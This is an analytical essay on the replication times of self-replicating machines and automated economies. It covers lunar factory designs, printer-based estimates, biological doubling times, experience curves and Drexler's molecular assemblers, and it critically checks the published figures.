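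| Precision instruments | Accuracy finer than that of the parts they check | Adjusting screws and shared reference gauges | Time spent on adjustment |
| Reagents | Rare elements, or long chemical supply chains | Recycling, or a different process | More equipment and energy |

Reagents are easy to overlook because they never appear in a parts list. If a refinery loses 10 kg of imported acid for every tonne of metal, building a 100-tonne copy takes a tonne of acid, even if the system makes all its own parts.

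Metzger and colleagues assume that the first, cruder machines built on the Moon from poor alloys would weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals from Earth and take correspondingly longer to make. A system that would have doubled every year would then double every two and a half years. If full closure slowed growth this much, the 96% closed system in the earlier example, with its fixed 100 tonnes of imports, would stay ahead of the fully closed one for about 22 years (ignoring wear), even though its growth is linear for most of that time. Giving up imports early therefore makes sense only if they are very expensive. Metzger and colleagues expect the extra weight to disappear by the fourth generation as the materials improve.

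An economy run by AI could do without ball bearings if it had to, but not without chips, because its workers run on them.

### Human labour as an import

If machines can do nearly everything, the human labor they still need is one more import, and its supply is nearly fixed. Binder argues that this still leaves much room for growth. If people must still do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument about moving workers to the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth would take about 4.3 years, and Binder expects that someone will probably have automated the rest by then.

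If production still needs human operators, the limit is stricter than for imported parts. A chip keeps working after delivery, so a fixed yearly supply of chips still adds new systems every year. But operators' labor is needed every day, so a fixed number of operators caps output, and growth stops when production reaches that cap.

The twentyfold figure also assumes that any freed worker can do the remaining work. If that work takes a skill that only a tenth of them can learn, output can double only once. But people who now work in shops and offices could also do this work, which would raise the limit for heavy industry.

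*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, considers a much stricter condition, that AI systems and their mines, factories and robots could keep expanding if every human died. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, calls this "a pretty late milestone" but thinks it more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

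Cotra and Lee disagree partly about hardware. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough AI. Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough, and worries even more about repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless however good its AI is. He expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with a person available to do the rest.

If people did 1% of the work, output could rise a hundredfold by Binder's arithmetic. But Lee points out a constraint that is not included in that arithmetic, which is that a mine in Chile needs someone at that particular mine. Suppose that people do 5% of the work, but each of them is busy only a tenth of the time and spends the rest waiting for something to break. Half the original workforce then has to stay on site, so output can only double before labour runs out. Larger sites would help, because one person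 could look after more machines.

Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this work, and that more capable systems could relearn it by trial and error. The problem is serious for machines that have to survive without people, but less so for a fast-growing economy that still has experienced engineers to ask.

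Cotra and Lee also differ on how many people a mostly automated industry would need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, and can imagine a stage where millions of robots need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would stay in the tens of millions or higher. If an industry of today's size came to need ten thousand workers instead of ten million, the original ten million could run an industry a thousand times larger. The industry could therefore double about ten times without more workers.

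## Engineering designs for self-replicating machines

Some engineers have designed compact systems that would copy themselves from the surrounding soil, on the Moon or in a desert, either without people or with people controlling them from Earth. The replication times given for these designs range from months to decades. They are useful evidence only where the designers calculated them from the speed of real equipment. The best-known figure, one year for a NASA lunar factory, was an assumption.

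### Von Neumann's machine and its tape

Von Neumann's kinematic machine, so called because it physically moves its parts, sits in a "sea" of spare parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how it would work. A memory tape tells the machine which part it needs. The machine picks up a part, checks it, throws it back if it is wrong and tries again. When it finds the right part, it joins that part to the ones it already has. The finished copy has no instructions, so the parent copies its own tape into it and switches it on.

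Von Neumann's self-replicating machine uses its tape in two ways, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the logic as three modules. A constructor builds whatever a tape describes, a copier duplicates the tape, and a controller runs one after the other. The tape describes the three modules but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. This answered a common objection that the machine would need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and separately copying it.

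Von Neumann worked out self-replication rigorously only for a mathematical model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. He described the physical machine informally and gave no replication time. It would spend much of its time searching for parts. With 1,000 kinds of part in equal numbers, random picking takes 1,000 tries on average to find the right one. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) simulates a replicator, made of simple blocks, that uses a branching sorter instead. Its sorting time rises only with the logarithm of the number of block types, so 1,000 types would need about ten two-way choices.

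A larger gap in these designs is that someone else supplies the parts. A NASA adviser asked why engineers couldn't program a lathe to reproduce itself. In a note included in Freitas and Gilbreath, W. E. Bradley replied that the lathe would also need a motor, a tool grinder and a way to make cutting tools. A replicator that starts from soil needs mines and refineries too.

### NASA's lunar factory

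In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team at the University of Santa Clara considered two designs for a lunar factory. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro worked on a factory that builds complete copies of itself, and their report, *Self-replicating systems*, includes a 20-year development plan. In one version, each factory makes three copies and then switches to making useful products, so there are 40 factories after three generations. The reference design assumes a solar power station of tens of gigawatts.

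The team's other design is a 100-tonne seed that grows outwards. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the floor, and chemical plants extract the elements, partly with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines cast metal and basalt parts and finish them with lasers, and assembly robots put the parts together under a roof of solar cells. Freitas and Gilbreath give these estimates for a seed that makes 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year:

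| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation transponders | 1 | – |
| Paving robots | 12 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20 | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6–7 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar roof | 22 | – |
| Whole seed | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

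The team chose both the 100 tonnes and the one-year replication time in advance. The mass was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it lay between earlier estimates for other designs. The team then estimated the mass of equipment needed to make 100 tonnes a year. The result was 63 to 146 tonnes, a range that included the chosen mass, so the team considered the design's feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated".

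The same figures give a replication time of 0.63 to 1.46 years, since 63 to 146 tonnes of equipment makes 100 tonnes a year. Both ends of this range look optimistic. The low end assumes that 137 kg of fabrication equipment makes its own weight in parts every 12 hours. At the high end, the seed needs 11.5 megawatts, but a solar roof 120 metres across would yield only about 2.3 megawatts at the 15% efficiency assumed for the other factory. A roof with five times the area would add 88 tonnes and lengthen the replication time to 2.3 years.

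These figures are in working years. The study's growth table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because the factory stops during the lunar night. The assumed replication time is therefore two calendar years, and the calculated range is 1.3 to 4.7 calendar years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists the factory's replication time as one year, without this adjustment.

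The study also forecasts that output could reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years. This again means working years, so it would take 20 years by the calendar. It also assumes that all the existing factories cooperate on building the next one, which gives

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

where T is the time in working years and N is the number of factories. In the long run, this multiplies the number of factories by 2.7 each working year, the same pace as a one-year payback time with immediate reinvestment. The doubling time is then about 17 calendar months. But the formula allows only half a year for building the second factory, when a single factory would need a full year. Correcting this more than halves the forecast, to about 455,000 tonnes. If each factory instead works alone on its own copy, output after ten working years is 51,200 tonnes.

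### How much of itself the lunar factory could make

The team tested whether the Moon could supply the factory's materials by calculating an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed for each kilogram of product. For a single element, this is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a machine that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. One batch of soil can supply every element, so the scarcest element sets the ratio for the whole machine.

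If the factory used the same 84 elements as American industry, full closure would require an extraction ratio of 2,984. The team's own design uses 18 elements and has a ratio of 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil per copy. Ratios of 2 to 14 were enough for 90% closure by mass with every mix of materials the team tested. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but importing the last 5–10% might well be cheaper.

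The case that the seed could make all its own parts is weaker. A strict test would need an inventory of everything in the seed, down to the screws and springs. The study relies instead on the general argument that existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite set of machines can make them all. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the set would weigh 100 tonnes or less.

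Controlling the factory also required machine intelligence that the team thought was two or three decades away. The team estimated that the factory would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which would now fit on a memory card.

### Other designs from soil and sunlight

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a replicating starship with a generation time of about 1,000 years. According to the space-exploration blog Centauri Dreams, the seed factory it carried would produce a new probe every 500 years, while *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives a replication time of 53.7 years for a mass of 443 tonnes. The 53.7 years probably covers copying the seed, the 500 years building a whole new starship, and the 1,000 years a full generation including the flight.

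In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a desert colony of machines to turn carbon dioxide into rock. According to Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself*, they concluded that this would take so much machinery that the machines would have to build themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes small robots called auxons that would scrape up soil, carry it to electric furnaces and turn the products into more solar cells, tracks and robots. The colony would double every three to six months. It would rely on the ten most common elements in the soil, which limits digging, but Lackner and Wendt did not show that it could make everything it needs. Their process also uses hydrogen at around 1,800°C, which could leak and explode in air.

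To double in three to six months, the whole colony, including its robots and furnaces, must have an energy payback time of no more than four to nine months. Today's solar panels alone take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. The colony would therefore need panels that take much less energy to make, such as the thin film in Binder's design.

Gregory Chirikjian, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a smaller start for lunar industry in 2004. Two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, weighing five to ten tonnes in all, would build a factory covering about a square kilometre under remote control from Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the robots would use relays and vacuum tubes instead of chips. Relays and tubes are much easier to make from lunar materials, but they are so bulky and slow that people or computers on Earth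 would probably have to make most of the decisions.

In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery (2016) also rules out making chips on the Moon and concentrates on printing electric motors, which would drive almost every other machine. His prototypes show how hard this is. The plastic parts of one motor had too much friction. A metal version worked, but turned only about once a second. For a more conventional motor, his team printed the steel layers of the core as a single piece, joined by struts that would let unwanted currents flow between them.

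Ellery counts growth in generations. If each one-tonne factory makes two copies per generation, one factory becomes about 1.6 million in 13 generations. A doubling then takes 0.63 of a generation, which is just over seven months if a generation lasts one year and more than six years if it lasts ten. *Self-Replicating Machines are the only means through which to spread* (Ellery, 2021) starts with ten tonnes instead of one but reaches a similar number of copies in 13 generations. The number of generations therefore can't be used to work out how long a larger factory would take to copy itself.

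### A replication time based on printer speed

Metzger and colleagues come closest to calculating a replication time from equipment that exists. Their first set of lunar machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes eight 3D printers, each of which makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. The machines run 70% of the time, when there is sunlight. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) puts the output of such a set at 24.5 tonnes a year and includes a scenario in which a fifth of the parts fail inspection. The following table starts from that output, and each row adds a less favourable assumption. The last column allows for the crude local alloys that would make the second generation 2.5 times as heavy.

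| Assumption | Output (tonnes per year) | Time to make 7.7 tonnes | Time for a set 2.5 times as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a kilogram an hour, 70% sunlight | 24.5 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Printers make 0.1 kg an hour | 4.9 | 19 months | 3.9 years |
| Sunlight 40% of the time | 2.8 | 2.7 years | 6.9 years |
| A fifth of parts fail | 2.2 | 3.4 years | 8.6 years |

When Metzger and colleagues wrote, commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the system has to reproduce them too. A 300-kg printer that makes 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time needs almost six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives about three months, which doesn't follow from its figures.) Metzger and colleagues therefore expect the machines to print moulds and cast most parts in metal. They think casting could easily reach 1 kg an hour.

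In the main model, generations are two years apart. At full speed, landing 41 tonnes on the Moon over several generations produces an industry of up to 40,000 tonnes. At half speed, only 12 tonnes have to land, but the industry reaches just 156 tonnes. Slow assembly can also hold up growth. If the robots assemble at a third of the expected speed, the mass to be landed roughly doubles, to 83 tonnes, because the early generations need more robots from Earth.

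| Design | Starting mass | Time per copy | Basis of the time | Feedstock | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years or more | Design study | Materials around another star | Full, as an aim |
| NASA's growing factory | 100 tonnes | 2 calendar years | Assumed | Lunar soil | Full in principle |
| Lackner and Wendt's colony | Uncertain | Doubles in 3–6 months | Rough calculation | Desert soil and air | Not shown |
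| Chirikjian's factory | 5–10 tonnes | – | – | Lunar soil | Nearly full, as an aim |
| Metzger and colleagues' industry | 7.7 tonnes | 2 years per generation | Assumed, then tested against printer speeds | Lunar soil and ice | Full by the sixth generation |
| Ellery's factory | 1 tonne | – | Growth counted in generations | Lunar soil | Nearly full, as an aim |
| Feynman's shed | 50 kg | 5 weeks | Calculated from a machine shop | Castings, electronics and other parts | Partial |

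The shortest time belongs to Feynman's shed, which starts with the most finished materials, while the lunar factories have to mine and refine theirs.

### Replication time and mass

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares such designs with living things. Its chart covers 126 species and nine artificial systems, with masses spanning nearly 20 orders of magnitude, and fits the line

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

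where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times as heavy therefore takes ten times as long. The survey says that Freitas's probe, the NASA factory and the auxons all lie close to the line, and suggests that replicators a metre or more in size would take months or years to copy themselves.

The formula matches the designs only loosely. For 100 tonnes, it gives ten years, against NASA's one or two. For the 443-tonne probe, it gives 15 years instead of 54. The survey plots the auxons at 20 kg and about four and a half months, where the formula gives 14 months. The 20 kg figure is also questionable, because a single auxon cannot copy itself and a whole colony, with furnaces eight metres long, can hardly weigh so little. Feynman's shed, which is not on the chart, would be about 15 times faster than the formula predicts.

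Almost all the data for the line come from organisms, and NASA's point on the chart uses an assumed replication time and an assumed mass, so the chart provides little evidence about machines. According to the survey, replication time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how much of the work others have done for it.

### What engineers have built

The 1980 NASA team proposed four stages of development that are useful for judging real machines. In phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy then has to make another copy. In phase B, it also assembles other products. In phase C, it receives only bars, sheets and ingots and has to make all the parts, including those of its own machine tools. In phase D, it starts from ore and soil.

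Laboratory machines have reached parts of phase A. Chirikjian's group built robots that assemble working copies of themselves from a few finished subsystems. In another of the group's demonstrations, a simple control circuit made of transistors embedded in LEGO blocks directed a robot to build a copy of the circuit. A conveyor belt fed the circuit coded instructions one line at a time, and the robot picked up blocks from three feeders and dropped them into place. The 2004 study quoted in Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* counted only two small efforts before 2003 that had achieved non-trivial physical self-replication.

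*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls the replication time of one LEGO robot "anomalously rapid" for its mass, and attributes this partly to the robot's simplicity. The replication time also excludes the work of the far larger factories that made the motors and chips inside the robot's modules. The NASA team gave the extreme example of an imaginary robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. This takes seconds, but the number of robots can grow only as fast as someone delivers robots without fuses. A replication time therefore means little unless the machine's feedstock is known. *FYI*, an archived post by a member of the team, lists feedstocks ranging from a hot gas of separate atoms to ready-made motors and chips.

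RepRap printers make their own plastic parts from raw filament. A more recent attempt is AutoFAB, a small automated factory. Dias built its first working prototype alone in six weeks. AutoFAB consists of the kinds of parts it makes, so Dias expects it will eventually be able to build itself. No one has completed phase C.

### How far to trust the designs

No complete system exists, so there is no measured replication time to check the designs against. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models the growth of humanoid robot numbers. It treats robots building robots as a separate process from ordinary manufacturing, and notes that the dependence of this process on the number of robots is "presently unmeasured".

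The designs also differ widely in how much energy they need per kilogram of machinery. If a working year means a full year of running time, NASA's factory uses about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, while Metzger and colleagues' first set uses 16. On Earth, producing aluminium alone takes about 21 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Metzger and colleagues' design gets some of its heat directly from sunlight, which may explain part of the gap. But if the energy estimate were off by a factor of several, the size of the solar array and the replication time would also change.

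Errors in such designs probably make replication look too fast more often than too slow, because a designer is more likely to forget a necessary machine than to include a useless one. But better technology can make replication faster than older designs suggest. NASA's mining robots weighed 4.4 tonnes, while Metzger and colleagues need only 0.35 tonnes of excavators for about half the yearly output. They base this saving partly on field tests.

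Breakdowns are harder to allow for. Designers can calculate how fast a printer prints, but only long trials would show how often a robot can repair another robot without help. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that replicators keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail, but failures too rare to stop growth can still slow it. Factories that double every two years grow at a rate of 0.35 per year. If a quarter of them fail for good each year, the rate falls to about 0.10 and the doubling time rises to seven years.

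## Living organisms as evidence of faster replication

Biologists, unlike the designers of self-replicating machines, have working examples to time. Many living things double in hours or days under good conditions:

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | Rich broth |
| The same | 21 minutes | Glucose and mineral salts |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | About 20 minutes | Rich broth |
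| The same | 55 minutes | Glucose and mineral salts |
| *Synechococcus*, a cyanobacterium | 1.9 hours | Constant light, 41°C, extra carbon dioxide |
| *Picochlorum celeri*, a microalga | 2–2.5 hours | Thin laboratory culture, about 35°C |
| Fruit fly | About 1 day | 29°C, every egg survives |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 2.3 days | 20°C |
| Rat | About 6 weeks | Good conditions |

The bacterial figures come from Brückner, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Is faster always better?*, a review of *V. natriegens* as a host for making proteins. *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality* reports that researchers have seen *V. natriegens* double in under ten minutes mainly in rich broth and only for short periods. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* describes the table's fast strain of cyanobacteria,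 which live on light. The alga's times come from Krishnan, Likhogrud and colleagues (2021), in *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*.

Davidson and Hadshar calculated the fly figure. An egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female lays up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. The calculation assumes that no eggs die, but if only a tenth survived, a steadily growing population would still double in just under two days, because the seven-day wait for adulthood limits growth more than the number of eggs does. Davidson and Hadshar take the six-week figure for rats from a school biology textbook.

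### Why larger organisms double more slowly

Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of Body Size and Temperature on Population Growth*, explain the pattern by metabolism. An organism's energy use rises with the 3/4 power of its mass, which they attribute to the branching networks that carry resources through its body. The energy needed to make a new individual rises in direct proportion to mass. Dividing the energy needed by the rate of energy use gives a time that rises with the 1/4 power of mass, so the maximum growth rate of a population follows

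r ∝ M^(−1/4) × e^(−E/kT).

Here M is body mass, T is body temperature, E is the energy barrier a reaction has to cross, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The last factor describes how chemical reactions speed up as temperature rises.

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, and a 100-kg robot would be 100 million times heavier. Under this rule, a one-day doubling time for the fly becomes 100 days for the robot.

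The slowdown may be weaker than that. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes, 2022) compares how fast individuals, not populations, can gain mass in 934 taxa spanning nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass. This maximum rate falls with about the 0.2 power of mass in animals and in single-celled eukaryotes that feed on organic matter, and with less than the 0.1 power in organisms that live on light. Among bacteria that feed on organic matter, larger ones grow faster. With a power of 0.2, the robot would take 40 days instead of 100.

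Lynch and colleagues suspect that part of the slowdown is genetic. Large organisms have smaller populations, in which slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance because natural selection is too weak to remove them. Engineers would have no reason to copy those defects, but they would still need to move materials around, and a large factory has its own branching networks of pipes, cables and conveyors. Machines also get faster as they shrink, for reasons unrelated to genetics.

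### The argument from flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar use these doubling times to estimate the technological limit. They reason that useful replicators must be complex enough to make the machines that make all the other machines in a modern economy. Bacteria may be too simple for this, but animals with brains can act on what they sense, so they might be capable of more sophisticated work. Fruit flies, which have brains, double in days, and rats, a more cautious example, double in weeks. Machines able to rebuild an economy might therefore double in days or weeks.

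In the introduction to its interview with Shulman, 80,000 Hours similarly suggested that a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate for a machine economy, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days.

Flies prove that physics allows a complicated object with sensors, muscles and a controller to copy itself in days. They don't rule out faster replication, so they don't justify calling days or weeks an upper bound on the speed, as Davidson and Hadshar do. They also don't show that a very different object could copy itself as quickly.

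The step from having a brain to rebuilding an economy is much harder to defend. Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be too weak and too simple to do this, and that nobody can program one. The only animals that have built an economy are people, whose population grows by about 4% a year at best. The argument therefore requires something that reproduces as fast as a fly and has the abilities of a person, and no known organism does both.

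Intelligence also delays reproduction in animals. *Slowly but Surely*, a study of primates, explains that species with larger brains mature more slowly because brain growth delays their development, and so they start to reproduce later. Machines could avoid this delay because a factory can make a robot's body and its chips at the same time, then load a trained AI in minutes. However, making robots requires a chip plant, while animals grow their brains without any separate facility.

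### Food, water and warmth

A fly's doubling time doesn't include the time it takes to grow the fly's food. Bacteria double faster in rich broth, which contains ready-made amino acids and other building blocks. When they have to make these from glucose and mineral salts, *V. natriegens* takes more than twice as long to double and *E. coli* almost three times as long. Even these longer times don't include growing the plants that made the glucose.

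Algae and cyanobacteria are a fairer comparison, because they start from light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. But they achieve two-hour doublings in thin cultures, under lamps and with extra carbon dioxide. Krishnan and colleagues also grew *P. celeri* in outdoor ponds in Arizona. Three times a week in the summer of 2020, they removed about 80% of each pond and refilled it with fresh medium. The algae had to grow fivefold each time to recover, or about one doubling a day, which is about a tenth of the laboratory speed. Algae in outdoor ponds get no light at night, and cells in a dense pond shade one another during the day.

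In their best month, the ponds turned about 3.8% of the sunlight into biomass. Binder's proposed solar film would turn about 20% into electricity and take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. One of the fastest-growing algae known therefore has no clear advantage outdoors over a thin sheet of plastic and perovskite, although the film hasn't been built and can't copy itself.

The algae also depended on people to supply tanks, paddle wheels, fertiliser and carbon dioxide. Once a pond is full, further growth requires another pond, which the algae can't build. *V. natriegens* uses more than twice as much oxygen per gram as *E. coli*, and Brückner and colleagues warn that big industrial tanks may not be able to deliver it fast enough.

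Temperature further limits the comparison between organisms and machines. *P. celeri* doubles in 2.5 hours at 35°C, but takes a day and a half at 13°C and about two weeks at 4°C. Furnaces for steel and glass run at well over 1,000°C, which no organism could survive. Organisms don't need furnaces because they make a narrow range of materials in water, chiefly proteins, fats and carbohydrates, with some minerals such as bone and shell. A cell of *V. natriegens* growing at nearly full speed has about 115,000 ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble its proteins, but no comparable machines make steel beams, copper wire or chips.

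Binder accepts that the fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every couple of hours. He objects that they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy. Trees support large structures but take years to grow them. He seems right about any economy made of algae, though an economy might use fast replicators only to get started.

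### Multiplying first and building later

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that small replicators could have instincts that make them stop copying themselves under certain conditions and start building more complex machines, or that AI systems could instruct them to switch. A reader of their paper suggested engineered creatures like fruit flies that would multiply every day or two, then merge by a kind of metamorphosis into large biological robots, which would build ordinary mines and factories.

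One of the paper's authors replied that metamorphosis changes a single animal and does not combine millions of them, and that bigger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce. The reader answered that only the flies would need to double quickly. This part of the proposal is sound, because a slow conversion would add time only once, at the end, rather than at every doubling. Starting from one kilogram, the billion tonnes of robots that the reader imagined would take 40 doublings, or 80 days at two days each.

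Feeding the flies would be difficult, because they would have to add half a billion tonnes in the last two days. If 70% of this is water and the flies turn algae into their own bodies without any loss, they would need about 2.4 million square kilometres of ponds, roughly the area of Algeria, which someone would have to build first. This assumes the ponds yield 31 grams of dry algae per square metre per day, which Krishnan and colleagues averaged over four months.

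A billion tonnes of biological robots would also mainly provide labour, which doesn't limit growth in Binder's model. His machine economy takes about seven months to double even with robots and computers doing all the work, industrial plants in emergency use and nothing built only for human workers. For it to double in weeks, the fast replicators would have to replace furnaces, power lines and machine tools as well as workers.

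### From yearly to weekly doubling

The other route to faster growth is gradual improvement. Manufacturers usually get better at making a product with practice, and an experience curve describes how its cost falls as cumulative production grows. Davidson and Hadshar combine such curves with their rule that halving the cost of making robots doubles how fast they multiply.

They express each curve as the number of times production must double before the cost halves. The studies they cite give 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, about three for the whole economy and only 0.2 for computer chips. The investment firm ARK Invest gives one doubling for robots, without publishing its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five. If n is that number and the first doubling takes a year, then after k doublings the next one takes

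2^(−k/n) years.

If n is 3, the fourth doubling takes six months and the seventh takes three months. To reach a doubling time of one week, production has to grow by a factor of 52^n, which is 52 if n is 1, 140,000 if n is 3 and 380 million if n is 5.

Robots can get cheaper without copying themselves faster, because the savings may come from lower wages or profit margins, and a fully automated economy has already eliminated wages. Waiting times also have to fall. In the earlier example with a half-year lag, making machines 100 times as productive only cut the doubling time from a year to 44 days. However, one reader argued that superintelligent engineers would need fewer doublings to halve a cost than human engineers have, which would make growth accelerate sooner.

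### Extrapolating to the Earth's capacity

Davidson and Hadshar then ask whether robots would fill the Earth before they became this fast. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the planet. If 5% of it powered robots that used 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 10¹⁴ of them. People have made fewer than 10⁵ humanoids, by their count in 2025, so production could grow by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings. Each n orders of magnitude of growth shorten the doubling time by one order of magnitude:

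| Doublings needed to halve the cost (n) | Final doubling time | Time for all 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 7.6 years |
| 3 | 9 hours | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 2 years |

They describe the three results as a few days, a few hours and less than a second. The last column comes from adding up the successive doubling times. It hardly changes with unlimited doublings, so the formula implies infinitely many robots within eight years.

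No robot could assemble another in 0.03 seconds, even if it were already holding the parts. The formula gives this result because it has no minimum, so the doubling time keeps shrinking as production grows, whatever the machines physically have to do. The six days in the top row come from the same formula with a less favourable n, so they don't show that doubling in six days is feasible either. Only the biological examples suggest where the improvement might stop. Based on the extrapolation, robots might reach that point before they run out of room, provided that the curves continue that far.

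Energy would slow the robots down before they reached the Earth's capacity. Making a 70-kg steel robot takes about 900 megajoules at today's 13 megajoules per kilogram. Building the last 50 trillion robots would use the full 5% of sunlight for 53 days, leaving none to run the existing ones. Even at the thermodynamic minimum for making steel, it would take 27 days. Lighter robots would need less energy, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth must slow as matter and energy run short. But they calculate the doubling time at the point where energy is scarcest.

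The starting point matters even more. Humanoids are new, so their production can grow a billionfold, but the world has already made enormous numbers of furnaces, pumps and power plants. Davidson and Hadshar call this a big uncertainty, since any kind of capital that improves more slowly could slow the growth of the rest. World energy use gives a rough idea of the effect. Growing from today's roughly 18 terawatts to 10,000 terawatts, or 5% of sunlight, takes about nine doublings instead of 30. If the first doubling again takes one year, the same formula gives a doubling time of 44 days after that growth if n is three, about the same as for rats, and more than three months if n is five.

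## Claims for molecular manufacturing and their critics

Evidence from organisms and small machine shops suggests that the fastest replicators would be tiny. In the 1980s the engineer Drexler proposed machines the size of large molecules, which he estimated could copy themselves in minutes or hours. Davidson and Hadshar treat such nanotechnology as the last of three stages of industrial growth, after human labour directed by AI and fully automatic robot factories.

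In molecular manufacturing, a machine presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece so that it bonds there, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet at random in a liquid. Phoenix (2003) calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single molecular machine placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of material. The proposal therefore needs trillions of machines working side by side, and others to join the small pieces into larger ones. Together they could also build more molecular machines, so the number of machines could double.

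### A copy in a thousand seconds

Drexler's first estimate appeared in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length. He imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. Its working part, the assembler, is a box with an arm a hundred atoms long. The arm follows instructions on a molecular tape and adds atoms, or small groups of them, to a growing copy. If the replicator contains N atoms and places r atoms a second, one copy takes

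T = N / r.

Drexler estimated that an assembler would have about a million atoms. Adding more arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer would bring the whole replicator to less than 150 million, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Starting from one, there would be 68 billion replicators after ten hours. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, so reaching a tonne would take 66 doublings, or about 18 hours, if there were enough raw chemicals.

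Drexler based his figure of a million atoms a second on two comparisons. The fastest enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm could swing fifty million times as often, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. The enzyme comparison makes the rate look easier to reach than it is, because an enzyme repeats one reaction, while an assembler has to fetch a new molecule and move to a new site each time.

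Later designs use quite different numbers. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) puts the smallest self-contained replicator at 70 million atoms. Drexler's textbook *Nanosystems* (1992) includes a simpler assembler, and Phoenix cites another by Ralph Merkle.

| Device | Atoms | Atoms placed per second | Time per copy |
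|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator of 1986 | 1 billion | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| The same without the safety margin | 150 million | 1 million | 2.5 minutes |
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 70 million | About 1 million | About 100 seconds |
| Drexler's simple assembler of 1992 | 20 million | 200 | 28 hours |
| Merkle's assembler | 1 billion | 10,000 | 28 hours |

The sizes differ by a factor of 50 and the speeds by a factor of 5,000, so speed matters more. The smallest device in the table is also one of the slowest. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, its actuators take ten million steps a second but complete only about 200 operations in that time. Each operation takes some 50,000 steps because simple hardware has to make complicated movements a little at a time.

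### Why Drexler turned to factories

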